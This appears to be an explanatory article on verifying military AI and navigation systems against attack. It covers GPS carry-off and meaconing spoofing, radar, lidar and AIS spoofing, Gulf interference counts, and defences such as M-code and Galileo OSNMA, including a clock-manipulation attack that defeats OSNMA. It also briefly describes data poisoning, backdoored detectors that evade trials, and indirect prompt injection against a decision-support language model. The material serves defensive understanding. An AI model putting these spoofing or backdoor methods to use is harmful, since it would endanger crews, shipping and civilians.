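# Verifying that military AI systems have not been spoofed or tampered with, and why commanders need to understand their decisions

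## What has to be verified in a military AI system?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to steer drones, pick out targets in camera and satellite images, combine readings from many sensors and draft intelligence summaries. Most of this software relies on learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from rules a person wrote. Verifying such a system means finding good grounds for relying on its output while an enemy is trying to corrupt it. The enemy may send false signals, arrange a scene that misleads the model, or change the model itself.

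### Learned models and their military uses

The numbers inside a learned model are its weights, and a model that recognises objects in images commonly has millions of them. Its developer starts with a large set of images, each with a label that a person has attached, such as "launcher" or "lorry". A training program then adjusts the weights in small steps until the model's outputs agree with the labels as well as possible. In symbols, write f(x; w) for the output that weights w give for image x, y for the correct label, and L for a measure of how far apart the two are. Training looks for weights that make the average error over n labelled examples small:

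average error = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the model processes unlabelled images. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these two phases the training stage and the deployment stage.

What happens while a system is in operation can affect its later training. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assumes that data from operations is used for further training. In such a system, a scene that an enemy stages for a drone could become part of the data used to train the next version of its model.

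In Ukraine, electronic warfare has been a main reason for putting learned models into drones. Many Ukrainian drones now have a "target lock", according to a former drone operator's account in HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. A person picks the target, and the software keeps the drone on it through the last seconds of flight if Russian interference cuts the link. Some systems also navigate by comparing camera images with stored maps, and Russia has equipped its Geran attack drones with similar navigation (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). This makes a drone less dependent on satellite signals but more dependent on its camera, and an enemy can manipulate the camera's view too.

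Further from the front, learned models are used in decision-support systems, software that gathers and ranks information or proposes options for a human decision-maker. The best-known example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Vision models trained on millions of labelled images draw yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and another component proposes which weapon to use on each target. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), users can also question the system in ordinary language through a large language model (a learned model that reads and writes text).

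Pentagon officials quoted in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, say Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. They also credit it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran. These claims come from the department that runs the system, and they concern speed and volume rather than accuracy. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence for the advocates' claim that Maven made targeting more precise or reduced harm.

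Speed also limits how much anyone can check by hand. Tom's Hardware relays an official's statement that Maven can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. It also cites a report that one Army corps now does with roughly 20 people what once took 2,000. Nobody claims that those 20 people review 1,000 recommendations an hour, but if they did, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

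### One report, from drone to commander

A reconnaissance drone, for example, uses a receiver to work out its position from satellite signals. Its camera photographs the ground, and a learned model on board, the detector, draws a box around one object and labels it "missile launcher". The onboard computer calculates the object's location from the drone's position and height and the camera's angle. The drone radios the label, the coordinates and a piece of the image to a decision-support tool, which sets them beside other reports and has a language model draft a short summary. A commander reads the summary and decides whether to strike.

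An enemy can interfere at any of these steps, beginning with the satellite signal. Jamming covers a signal with noise, so the receiver gets nothing usable. Spoofing feeds a system false input made to look genuine, such as a counterfeit satellite signal. A crew will usually notice jamming because the position reading drops out, but after successful spoofing the reading looks normal. The computer locates the launcher by adding an offset to the drone's own position, so if counterfeit signals shift the drone's apparent position by 800 metres, the launcher also moves 800 metres on the commander's map. The detector's output does not reveal the error, because the detector analyses only the picture.

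The enemy can also change what is in front of the camera without tampering with any signal. A decoy launcher may draw a strike onto an empty field. A pattern painted on a real launcher may make the detector miss it. Inputs altered to make a model err are called adversarial examples, and often a person would not notice the change or be misled by it. *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019) opens with an invented battle in which an enemy tricks the vision system of a US tank brigade into classifying grenade flashes as cannon fire. The brigade fires on its own side and loses six soldiers. The story is adapted from a real event in which the tanks had no such vision system, so the trick does not depend on machine learning.

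The drone itself, as built, loaded and maintained, also has to be verified. Tampering means changing the system's training data, weights, software or hardware. An enemy with access to the training images can corrupt them so that the model learns something the enemy wants (data poisoning). One with access to the training process or the weights can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The definition in NIST's *tampering* entry more broadly covers any unauthorised change to data, which would include a report altered during radio transmission. The narrower sense is more useful for the drone because it distinguishes an enemy who changes the system from one who changes its inputs.

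The enemy can block the drone's report on the radio link or try to insert a forged one. False entries can also reach the decision-support tool through any of the other feeds. A document that analysts collect may contain text written to act as an instruction to the language model, an attack that Vassilev and colleagues list as indirect prompt injection. *DASH* (2025), a study of teams made up of ground robots, AI agents and human analysts, counts the analysts among the targets too, since an adversary can win their trust and bias their decisions.

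### Three separate questions

A commander who wants to know whether to believe the launcher report is really asking three things:

- Is the input real?
- Is the model on the drone the one that the force approved?
- Does the approved model behave as intended?

It is easy to verify a system's inputs, its behaviour or which model is on board and assume that this covers all three. Research does not always separate them either. *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of attacks on systems that follow a target by camera, sorts earlier work on autonomous systems into sensor security and AI security. Those categories cover inputs and behaviour well enough, but they have no obvious place for verifying which model is on board, which is a matter of files, hardware and custody.

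Suppose the drone carries exactly the approved weights and its detector correctly identifies a launcher. Counterfeit satellite signals have given the drone a false position, however, so it reports the coordinates of a farm. Testing the detector or inspecting its weights would not have caught this error.

Now suppose the signals are genuine and the approved model did well in every trial, but someone at a depot has replaced the weights file on this aircraft with one that ignores launchers carrying a certain mark. The trial results, though accurate, don't apply to the replacement because the trials tested a different file.

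In the remaining case, the signals are genuine and the file matches the approved one bit for bit, but the detector labels a timber lorry "missile launcher" because, from that height and in that light, the lorry looks like the launchers in the training images.

Each question concerns a different property. Authenticity means that an input or file comes from its stated source. NIST's *authenticity* entry defines it similarly, as "the property that data originated from its purported source". Integrity means that an input, file or model has not changed since someone approved it. Some definitions merge the two. IEEE's *Authenticity* page, for example, requires data to come from its stated source and also to be unaltered. However, a file can have one property without the other. A weights file may come from its stated supplier but have been damaged later, and a file may be unchanged since its approval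 even though its supposed author never wrote it. Robustness is how far a model keeps giving correct outputs when its input is disturbed, by chance or by an enemy, and it belongs to the question about behaviour.

Vassilev and colleagues use "integrity violation" to mean any attack that forces a system to produce the outputs an attacker wants. Painting a launcher so that a detector misses it would count, even though the detector's weights have not changed since it was approved.

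Decoys and backdoors are hard to classify. A decoy is a fake object that the camera records accurately, so the signal is authentic and the fault lies in the system's behaviour, because the force wants it to report only real launchers. How to classify a backdoor depends on when it was inserted. If someone inserts it after approval, a comparison with the approved file will show that the weights have changed. A backdoor already present at approval is part of the approved file, so the comparison will not detect it. Ordinary trials may miss it too, since attackers design backdoored models to keep their standard performance, as *DASH* notes.

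### What the enemy knows and can reach

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie between the two, for instance when the attacker has the weights but not the training data. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have. A military detector has no public interface, so an enemy on the ground sees only what the drone does next and whether a strike follows, which is much less than most black-box experiments allow.

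A captured drone changes that if the enemy can read its memory. The enemy then has the model's weights, and so a working copy of the detector on which to test paint schemes in private. Under the taxonomy, this is still strictly a grey-box attack because the enemy lacks the training data, but it gives the enemy most of what matters.

Attackers also differ in which parts of a system they can access. Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities, though one, the "label limit", is a restriction that prevents attackers from choosing the labels of training examples. The other five match the places where an enemy might reach the drone. In this list, "testing data" means any input the model receives in use.

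| Access | What the enemy can do | Capability in Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Set out decoys, paint or cover real launchers | Control of testing data |
| The radio link | Counterfeit satellite signals, forge reports (or simply jam both) | Control of testing data, where the false signal feeds a model |
| The supply chain | Corrupt training images, alter weights or code | Control of training data, model or source code |
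| A captured drone | Copy the weights, try inputs on the detector | Query access, plus knowledge of the model |

Access to the scene is the easiest of these to get and the least like a conventional computer attack. Waltzman and Szayna point out that the classical definition of a security breach involves unauthorised access to a system, whereas someone can deceive a learned model by showing it something. In one experiment they cite, turning a revolver in the picture made a vision system identify it as a mousetrap. Planting a backdoor through training data takes more work, because the enemy must corrupt the training images and later put the trigger in front of the camera.

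### Why ordinary software checks do not carry over

An engineer checking the drone's motor controller can start from a written requirement, for example that the motors must not start while the safety switch is on. The engineer can trace the requirement to particular lines of code, test each path through them and, for some programs, prove that it holds for every input.

The detector has no such requirement to start from. The force wants the model to report a launcher when, and only when, there is one in the picture, but nobody can define a launcher in terms of pixels. "A long vehicle carrying tubes" would include some pipe lorries and exclude a launcher under netting. Developers train a model on examples because they cannot write the rule, so they have no rule to check the weights against afterwards. The nearest thing to a specification is the formula for the average error, which covers only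 the n images in the training set. As Waltzman and Szayna put it, operators may know what a system was meant to learn but cannot be sure what it has learned.

Engineers can still apply the usual methods to the code around the model. They can show that the program multiplies pixels by weights correctly, but a correct program will still compute the wrong answer from bad weights. They can also write rules for some properties of the model itself, for instance that the label must not change when every pixel changes by less than some small amount. Waltzman and Szayna hoped that formal verification of key properties might avert critical vulnerabilities. But a detector could satisfy this stability rule while labelling every fuel tanker a launcher. Vassilev and colleagues caution more generally that the widely used learning algorithms lack the information-theoretic security proofs found in cryptography,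 and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work.

Faults are also hard to find afterwards. When a conventional program fails, an engineer can usually find the line responsible and correct it. After a false launcher report, the engineer has millions of numerical weights to inspect and no faulty line to find. A model is opaque when people cannot work out from its weights why it gave an output. Opacity is distinct from predictability, which is how well a person can say in advance what a system will do in given conditions. A crew that has flown with the same detector for months may predict its mistakes over familiar ground quite well without being able to explain any of them.

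## How are sensors and signals spoofed in war?

Counterfeit satellite signals could make the drone's launcher appear 800 metres from its true position on the commander's map because a navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals. Anyone who can feed it signals with different timing can change the position it calculates. Radar, lidar and ship-tracking systems have a similar weakness because they also depend on assumptions about where their signals came from.

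### How a receiver turns time into position

Every satellite in a navigation system such as the American GPS broadcasts the time and its own location. The receiver compares the time of sending with the time of arrival and multiplies the difference by c, the speed of light, to get its distance from the satellite. Three such distances would fix its position if its clock were perfect. Receivers have cheap clocks, though, so the clock error is a fourth unknown, which is why a receiver typically needs four satellites in view, the number given in Hunt's *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*. If satellite i is at sᵢ, the receiver is at r and its clock is wrong by b, then:

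measured distanceᵢ = |sᵢ − r| + c·b

Four satellites give four of these equations, enough to solve for b and the three coordinates of r.

Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so if one satellite's signal arrives a microsecond late, the receiver overestimates its distance to that satellite by about 300 metres and calculates the wrong position. If every signal is late by the same microsecond, the calculated position doesn't change, because the equations treat the shared delay as an error in the receiver's clock, and only the calculated time is wrong. A spoofer therefore has to change the delays relative to one another to shift a target's calculated position.

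The genuine satellite signal is not hard to overpower. It travels more than 20,000 kilometres to the ground, as Hunt notes from a Royal Institute of Navigation report, and arrives very faint. Received power falls with the square of distance, so a transmitter 20 kilometres from the target, a thousand times closer than the satellite, needs roughly a millionth of the power to deliver an equally strong signal.

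Imitating the signal is not hard either. The format of civilian signals is public, so any manufacturer can build a receiver and an attacker can generate signals that fit the format. Most civilian receivers treat a signal in the right format as coming from a satellite. Since 2025, however, Europe's Galileo system has offered data that a suitable receiver can authenticate.

### Carry-off and meaconing

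In a carry-off attack, the attacker first sends counterfeit signals that match the timing of the genuine satellite signals as they reach the target, so the receiver's calculated position does not change. The attacker then raises the power of the counterfeit signals until the receiver follows them instead of the satellites, and slowly shifts their timing away from the real values. The reported position drifts away from the true one with no jump and no loss of signal. The attacker must know quite precisely where the target is, which is a serious obstacle when the target is an enemy aircraft.

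Meaconing (from "masking beacon") involves no counterfeit at all. The attacker picks up genuine signals at one place and rebroadcasts them more strongly. Each signal has then travelled from its satellite to the attacker's antenna, at a point m, and from there has covered the same extra distance d to the target:

measured distanceᵢ = |sᵢ − m| + d + c·b

When the receiver solves these equations, it gets m, the position of the attacker's antenna, and d becomes part of the clock error. Armed forces encrypt some navigation signals so that nobody without the key can generate them, but an attacker can replay an encrypted signal without decoding it.

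When one transmitter broadcasts counterfeit satellite navigation signals over a wide area, their relative timing is the same wherever they are received, so every receiver that follows them computes the same position. Ships many kilometres apart then appear on tracking maps as a tight cluster.

### From test range to battlefield

In 2012 a team from the University of Texas at Austin spoofed a small helicopter drone. Counterfeit satellite signals made the hovering drone appear to be climbing, so its autopilot flew it down. A year later engineering students from the same university took spoofing equipment aboard a luxury yacht, the White Rose of Drachs, gradually overpowered the real satellite signals and changed the yacht's course. Both tests were done with the consent of the vehicles' operators.

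Iran had already captured a US RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy reconnaissance drone, in December 2011. An Iranian engineer told a newspaper that his country had hijacked it by deceiving its navigation, and Iran has also said that it used meaconing, among other techniques. American officials blamed a malfunction. The Texas tests make the Iranian account more believable than it was in 2011, but they involved civilian signals. If the drone was using encrypted signals, Iran would have had to replay genuine ones, or jam the encrypted ones and rely on the drone falling back on civilian ones. Both methods are possible in principle, but the public evidence does not settle whether Iran used either.

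Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made interference with satellite navigation routine, because both sides used drones in large numbers and many drones steer by satellite. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation, described interference to Hunt as an "easy, straightforward shield" against drones. According to *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat* by Windward, a company that sells ship-tracking data, Russia now interferes with satellite navigation at all its oil export ports to deter drone attacks. Windward placed almost a fifth of the interference events it recorded worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 in the Black Sea.

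Wartime interference also affects civilian ships and aircraft. A pilot told Hunt that cockpit maps had shifted by up to a mile and that false altitude readings had set off "pull up" commands. Interference is also common around the Baltic. On 9 November 2026, interference affected about 140 airliners over the North Sea for some 20 minutes, according to Ta Nea's *Ρωσικό πολεμικό πλοίο ύποπτο για παρεμβολές GPS σε 140 επιβατικές πτήσεις* (2026). Seven crews told Dutch controllers that they had lost the GPS signal, which points to jamming rather than spoofing. A Russian warship was escorting three cargo ships nearby. Hexbird, the aviation data company that located the probable transmitter, said its analysis neither identified the convoy as the source nor ruled it out.

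### Counting ships in the Gulf

The largest body of evidence comes from the war between the United States, Israel and Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Within a day, ships in the Gulf were appearing on tracking maps as if they were at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian soil.

Most of the published counts come from two commercial trackers, Windward and Lloyd's List Intelligence. Windward's figures appear in press reports such as The Indian Express' *Why GPS jamming around the Strait of Hormuz has become a major* and Gulf News' *Strait of Hormuz crisis*. *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf*, in Lloyd's List, gives those of Lloyd's List Intelligence. A witness from Satellite Applications Catapult, a British technology centre, gave the June figure to a UK parliamentary hearing covered in The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills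 as Iran steps up jamming* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Ships affected | Area | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Over 1,100 in 24 hours | Middle East Gulf | Windward |
| 28 February to 3 March | 655 in total | Middle East Gulf | Lloyd's List |
| 7 March | Over 1,650 | Wider region | Windward, in The Indian Express |
| June | 970 a day | "Strait of Hormuz" | Witness, in The National |
| 21 October | 293 | Gulf and Gulf of Oman | Windward, in Gulf News |

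Windward found more ships in one day than Lloyd's List Intelligence found in four, so the two trackers must be counting differently. Windward's own reports also conflict. Its March report gives 1,100 ships for the first 24 hours, but its later review gives the same number for the first two weeks. The June figure cannot refer to ships passing through the strait, because traffic there averaged about 138 ships a day in 2025, according to the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which issues security advisories to shipping. The figure presumably includes ships waiting nearby.

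Subject to those reservations, interference rose sharply in the first week of March and was still heavy in June, during a ceasefire that UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) dates from 8 April to 8 July. UKMTO is the British service that collects ships' incident reports.

There were far fewer ships to affect, so the October figure does not by itself show that interference had eased. UKMTO put visible transits of the strait at about 4% of their pre-war average in the week to 7 August. Ships that stop broadcasting their positions also drop out of the figures, as JMIC had warned in March. On 12 November JMIC reported that interference had increased in the Gulf and was persisting in the strait.

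Worldwide figures don't resolve this. Windward recorded about 978,000 events in the first quarter of 2026, or nearly 10,900 a day, with 98% of them in the Gulf region. For the third quarter it reported 5,131 a day, almost unchanged from the second, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*. That would be about half the first-quarter rate. But the same report gives 124,235 distinct ships affected in the third quarter, compared with Windward's earlier figure of 6,700 for the last quarter of 2025. This 18-fold rise is hard to reconcile with the drop in daily events unless the company changed what it counts.

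The counts also do not separate spoofing from jamming. Windward uses "GPS jamming" both for areas where receivers get no position and for areas where they get a false one. In May, Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) reported that about 120 ships appeared in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi, apparently doing nearly 50 knots while staying in place, and attributed this to "signal jamming". In the terms used here, it looks like spoofing, because noise alone would not have given all those ships a false position in the same place.

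Trackers also mostly recognise interference by its absurd positions, so their counts would miss a careful carry-off attack, which produces a plausible track. This may be the most important gap for military purposes. Shipping analysts concluded that spoofing, possibly of this kind, had probably drawn the British tanker Stena Impero into Iranian waters before Iran seized it in 2019.

It is also unclear who is responsible for the interference in the Gulf. Iran is the main suspect, but the Texas Radionavigation Lab's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* describes interference by both sides as likely. Gulf states may be spoofing signals along their own coasts to divert Iranian Shahed drones, even though this would disrupt navigation for their own ships and delivery drivers.

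### False echoes, false ships and false heat

Radar also works by timing, measuring how long a pulse takes to return as an echo. Because the pulse travels out and back, each microsecond of delay corresponds to 150 metres of range. An aircraft can record the pulse and transmit a copy slightly later, which makes a false aircraft appear on the radar screen, further away than the real one. Several copies with different delays produce several false aircraft. This works because the radar processes any pulse resembling its own as an echo from a solid object at the distance the delay implies.

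Radar spoofing has a close equivalent to carry-off. A stronger copy of the aircraft's echo first arrives together with the true echo, then a little later each time. A radar tracking the aircraft follows the copy and loses the aircraft.

Lidar measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, as radar does with radio waves, and builds a three-dimensional map of points from them. An attacker who shines laser pulses into the sensor at the right moment adds points where there is nothing, so a vehicle may brake or swerve for an obstacle that does not exist. As with radar, the attack works if the sensor treats the attacker's signal as its own reflected pulse. Lidar works over short distances, so tiny timing errors matter, and an error of ten nanoseconds (billionths of a second) shifts a point by 1.5 metres. Published demonstrations come largely from research on self-driving cars. On a battlefield,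 the attacker would also have to keep a beam on a small, moving sensor, which is much harder than covering a stretch of sea with radio signals.

Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to avoid collisions by broadcasting their identity, position and speed over radio. These messages are easy to forge because receivers don't verify them. A crew may unknowingly broadcast a false position because its satellite navigation receiver has been spoofed, or it may deliberately transmit false data. Smugglers of sanctioned oil have deliberately faked AIS data for years, sometimes using the identities of scrapped ships.

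A spoofed signal may even represent a ship that does not exist. On 22 November 2026 a loaded Iranian supertanker called the Khat Shekan appeared on some tracking sites, and by the next day it had seemingly sailed past the US naval blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that it had no earlier voyages and no International Maritime Organization number, which a ship keeps for its whole working life. Several other tracking services did not show it. Analysts doubt that there is any such ship (its name means "Line Breaker") and believe that the reported position was very probably false. They suspect Tehran was sending a message about how much harder it can make the monitoring of traffic.

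Decoys are fake objects that sensors measure accurately. The US Army used inflatable tanks in Europe in 1944, and modern decoys work on the same principle. An inflatable tank has the right outline on camera, a reflective surface returns a strong radar echo, and a heater looks like a warm engine on a thermal camera. The enemy is fooled by assuming that only a real tank would produce these readings. A decoy has to resemble a real tank only to the sensors the enemy uses, so an unheated inflatable may pass in daylight photographs but fail under a thermal camera. Unlike many adversarial examples, decoys generally fool people as well as software.

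### What automation adds

Anyone who sees a report of a tanker crossing the desert at 50 knots knows that something is wrong, but a program receives that report as a latitude, a longitude and a speed, and will keep using them in its calculations unless someone has written a rule to reject them.

Spoofing in the Gulf has misled ship-tracking software on a large scale. The software looks for ships that stop alongside each other at sea, because crews transfer sanctioned oil that way. When spoofing gives scattered ships the same position, the software records a meeting. Windward (2026), in its report on the second quarter, counted 3.35 million false meetings since the war began. There were another 8,487 on 21 October, when the company found only 293 affected ships. In June 2025, during an earlier round of fighting between Israel and Iran, false positions that placed ships on land also generated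 false port calls in Iran and set off sanctions alerts in several screening systems.

Windward could count those meetings only because its software had identified them as false. Programs can catch impossible speeds faster than people can, but what they catch depends on what their designers thought to look for, and they may miss a wrong position that is physically possible. Windward recommends checking AIS against satellite images, radar and radio detection, which is sensible advice even though the company sells a product that does this.

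Agreement between instruments can be misleading too. In October 2025, JMIC (2025) reported that satellite navigation interference was affecting ships' electronic charts, radar plotting aids, AIS and distress radios. All four use the satellite position, so an officer who sees the same position on each can't treat the agreement as independent confirmation. AIS also broadcasts the error to other users. Todd Humphreys of the Texas group calls the result "just chaos on your electronic chart display" in Radionavigation Lab's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

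A former head of UK Space Command told the parliamentary hearing that 3,000 systems in an army brigade rely on space, according to The National. If the same false signals shifted both a drone's reported coordinates and an AIS track, the two would seem to confirm each other in a targeting tool that used both.

A drone goes a step further because its position feeds directly into its steering. Common drone sensors include gyroscopes, accelerometers, a barometer and a satellite receiver, all supplying the flight controller continuously, as described by Rout and Kumar (2025), in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*. Fusion software combines such readings, usually giving more weight to those with smaller expected errors. For one coordinate, with a satellite reading x₁ and an estimate x₂ from the motion sensors, whose expected errors are σ₁ and σ₂, the textbook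 formula is:

combined position = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose the software uses an expected error of 5 metres for the satellite receiver and 100 metres for the motion sensors, whose estimate gets worse the longer they run uncorrected. The satellite reading then gets 99.75% of the weight. If spoofing puts it 800 metres off and the motion sensors are exactly right, the combined position is still wrong by 798 metres. The satellite reading keeps this weight during the attack because σ₁, the 5-metre figure, is the receiver's expected error when nobody is spoofing it.

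A simple consistency check would reject a sudden 800-metre jump, so carry-off shifts the false position gradually, for example by a metre at a time. Each new reading then falls well within the expected 5 metres, and the software uses it to correct the motion sensors' estimate. The software compares the next false reading with an estimate that the last one has already shifted. The autopilot steers to keep the reported position on the planned route, so the real aircraft leaves the route while the operator's screen shows it on course.

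## How can a force check that a signal or image is authentic?

A receiver that accepts any signal in the right format will follow a spoofer off course. To prevent this, a force can give its receivers a secret that the spoofer lacks, measure physical properties of the signal that are hard to fake, or compare the reading with those from other sensors. All three methods are most developed in satellite navigation, partly because so many weapons and vehicles depend on it.

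### Encrypted military signals

A navigation satellite transmits a ranging code, a long, fast sequence of pulses called chips, each worth +1 or −1. The receiver generates the same sequence and shifts it in time until it best matches the incoming signal, then uses the size of that shift to work out when the signal arrived. Civilian ranging codes are public, so a spoofer can generate them just as easily.

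The chips of a military code depend on a secret key, so they look random to a spoofer without the key, who cannot predict which come next. Military GPS receivers decrypt the older military code with a Selective Availability Anti-Spoofing Module (SAASM), which every newly deployed US military receiver has had to use since late 2006. Earlier modules needed secret keys delivered by courier or loaded at a secure site. A SAASM receiver can accept new encrypted keys over ordinary channels, and a protective coating makes it harder to study the circuits of a captured receiver.

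GPS satellites launched since 2005 carry M-code, the newer military signal. Many older military receivers found the civilian signal first and used it to lock on to the encrypted one, a dependence that an enemy could exploit. An M-code receiver can lock on without the civilian signal. M-code also puts most of its power at frequencies away from the civilian signal, so a force can jam civilian GPS over a battlefield and still navigate.

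A briefing by the U.S. Space Force (2026) listed 32 satellites in the constellation in April, against a requirement for 24. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin (2026), promises that the next series, which it was still building that month, will improve resistance to jamming more than 60-fold. This would help an M-code receiver pick up the real signal, but resistance to jamming does not establish that a signal is authentic.

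Getting receivers and keys to everyone who needs them is harder. Strout (2021), in *BAE Systems to deliver first M-Code GPS User Equipment to Germany*, reported that Germany would be the first recipient of M-code-ready receivers, about 16 years after the first satellite carrying the signal was launched. Each receiver also needs keys and someone accountable for them, which is more practical for an aircraft than for a cheap drone that a unit expects to lose within days. Many small drones therefore fly with civilian receivers. Encryption also does not stop meaconing, the rebroadcasting of genuine signals.

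### Galileo's public tags

Europe's Galileo system has a different problem to solve, because it wants anyone in the world to be able to check its civilian signal and nobody to be able to forge it. Its answer is Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Satellites broadcast a short tag with their data and release the key needed to check the tag only afterwards. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, set out, the scheme works like this:

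1. The operators pick a random secret key, K_N, and run it through a hash function, a calculation that is quick to do and practically impossible to reverse. They hash the result again, and so on down to a root key K₀. Each key comes from the one above it: Kᵢ = Hash(Kᵢ₊₁).
2. They sign K₀ with a conventional digital signature. The receiver verifies the signature with Galileo's public key and stores K₀.
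3. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data, including its orbit and clock corrections, in a 30-second block.
4. In the next block it broadcasts a tag, computed from the data and a key that nobody outside the system has seen yet.
5. In the block after that it discloses the key. The receiver hashes the key repeatedly to see whether it leads back to K₀. If so, the receiver computes the tag for itself and compares it with the one it stored.

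The satellites release the keys in the reverse of the order in which they were calculated, starting from the K₀ end. Someone who has K₅ can hash it to get K₄, K₃ and so on down to K₀, all of which are already public, but cannot get K₆. A forger who wants to tag false data before the key is released has to guess the tag. Tags are 40 bits long, so each guess has about a one in a trillion chance of being right. A conventional signature would be more than ten times as long, and each Galileo satellite has room for only 20 bits of authentication data a second.

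The receiver must be sure that it received a tag before the key's release, because once a key is released, anyone can use it to make a valid tag for any data. It therefore needs a clock that agrees with Galileo's to within 30 seconds, and it cannot take the time from the signal it is checking. For receivers with less accurate clocks, Galileo also sends some tags whose keys are released a further five minutes later. These tags work with a clock that is up to 330 seconds off, according to *Improving Galileo OSNMA Time To First Authenticated Fix* (Galan, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues, 2024).

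Waiting for keys also delays the first position. Galileo receivers have typically needed 30 to 60 seconds to find an ordinary position. Galan and colleagues calculate that an authenticated position takes 90 to 119 seconds with the straightforward method, even when the receiver already holds the root key. They cut the average to 69 seconds under open sky, with a best case of 44, by using data from partly received blocks. The delay matters most at launch, because orbit data changes slowly and a drone already in flight can keep using data it has authenticated while it waits for the next key.

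OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reported that new trucks and buses registered in the EU must have tachographs that support it, and that Romania requires Galileo-authenticated positioning in its new patrol vessels. Galileo also plans to authenticate GPS's civilian navigation data. But the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) limits OSNMA, when used alone, to uses where a failure could not injure anyone, and rates its protection below governmental standards. It refers defence users to Galileo's encrypted Public Regulated Service, whose receivers need official certification.

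### Why replay still works

The OSNMA tag protects the navigation data, which gives the receiver the satellite's position and clock correction, but it does not protect the signal's arrival time. The receiver measures arrival time from the ranging code, and Galileo's civilian ranging code is public. An attacker can therefore rebroadcast the real data, with its tags untouched, on a ranging code with altered timing. The receiver will verify the tags but calculate the wrong position. In its comparison of services, the European Union's document lists OSNMA as authenticating data but not ranging.

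The attacker must still get the relayed data to the victim before the 30-second limit expires, and the tags contain bits that nobody can predict. This is why *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide*, by the EU's space agency, EUSPA, describes spoofing as significantly harder under OSNMA, without claiming that the service prevents it. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers altered the code timing of relayed signals, but its receiver did not support OSNMA, so the result is weak evidence about receivers that do.

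In their own experiments, they attacked two commercial receivers and two software-based ones, all with OSNMA, and every attack passed authentication. Before sending any false signal, the attacker sets the receiver's clock back, for example by forging replies from an internet time server, so that old signals appear current. The attacker can then replay a recording, or use keys that have since become public to forge signals for any place at a past time. The attacks worked without breaking the cryptography, because the receiver compared the signal's time with a clock that the attacker had already changed.

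How far this applies to a military drone depends on where the drone gets its time. A drone with a protected clock, set before launch, is hard to attack this way. One that has been in storage for a year and takes the time from whichever network it finds is vulnerable in much the same way as the receivers in the experiment. *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (2024) proposes a more secure protocol for setting receivers' clocks over a network. TESLA is the delayed-key method that OSNMA uses.

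### Marking the ranging code

The American design called Chimera is meant to authenticate orbit data and range measurements together, whereas OSNMA does not authenticate the range measurements, according to a fact sheet from the Air Force Research Laboratory, AFRL (2019). The satellite replaces a small share of the chips in its civilian ranging code with secret markers, whose positions and values depend on a key that becomes available later. The receiver records the raw signal and, once it has the key, checks the recording for the markers. A spoofer who transmitted an ordinary public code will have the wrong chips in those places.

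To copy the markers live, a spoofer would have to read individual chips as they arrive. On a small antenna, each chip is far weaker than the background noise. A receiver can find a known code in that noise by adding up thousands of chips, but a spoofer can't use this method to read a single unknown chip immediately. A large dish could read individual chips. The markers also don't prevent plain meaconing, in which an attacker records and rebroadcasts the whole signal, markers included, though the copy always arrives later than the original.

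Chimera has a slow channel and a fast one. On the slow channel, the receiver gets its keys from the satellite and can check the signal about every three minutes. On the fast channel, the keys arrive over a separate link, such as the internet, and the receiver can check every few seconds. Three minutes is a long time for a drone, so *GPS Spoofing Resilience via NMA/Watermarks Authentication and IMU Prediction* (Esswein and Psiaki, 2026) analyses how accurately an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation, can be used to estimate the drone's position between checks.

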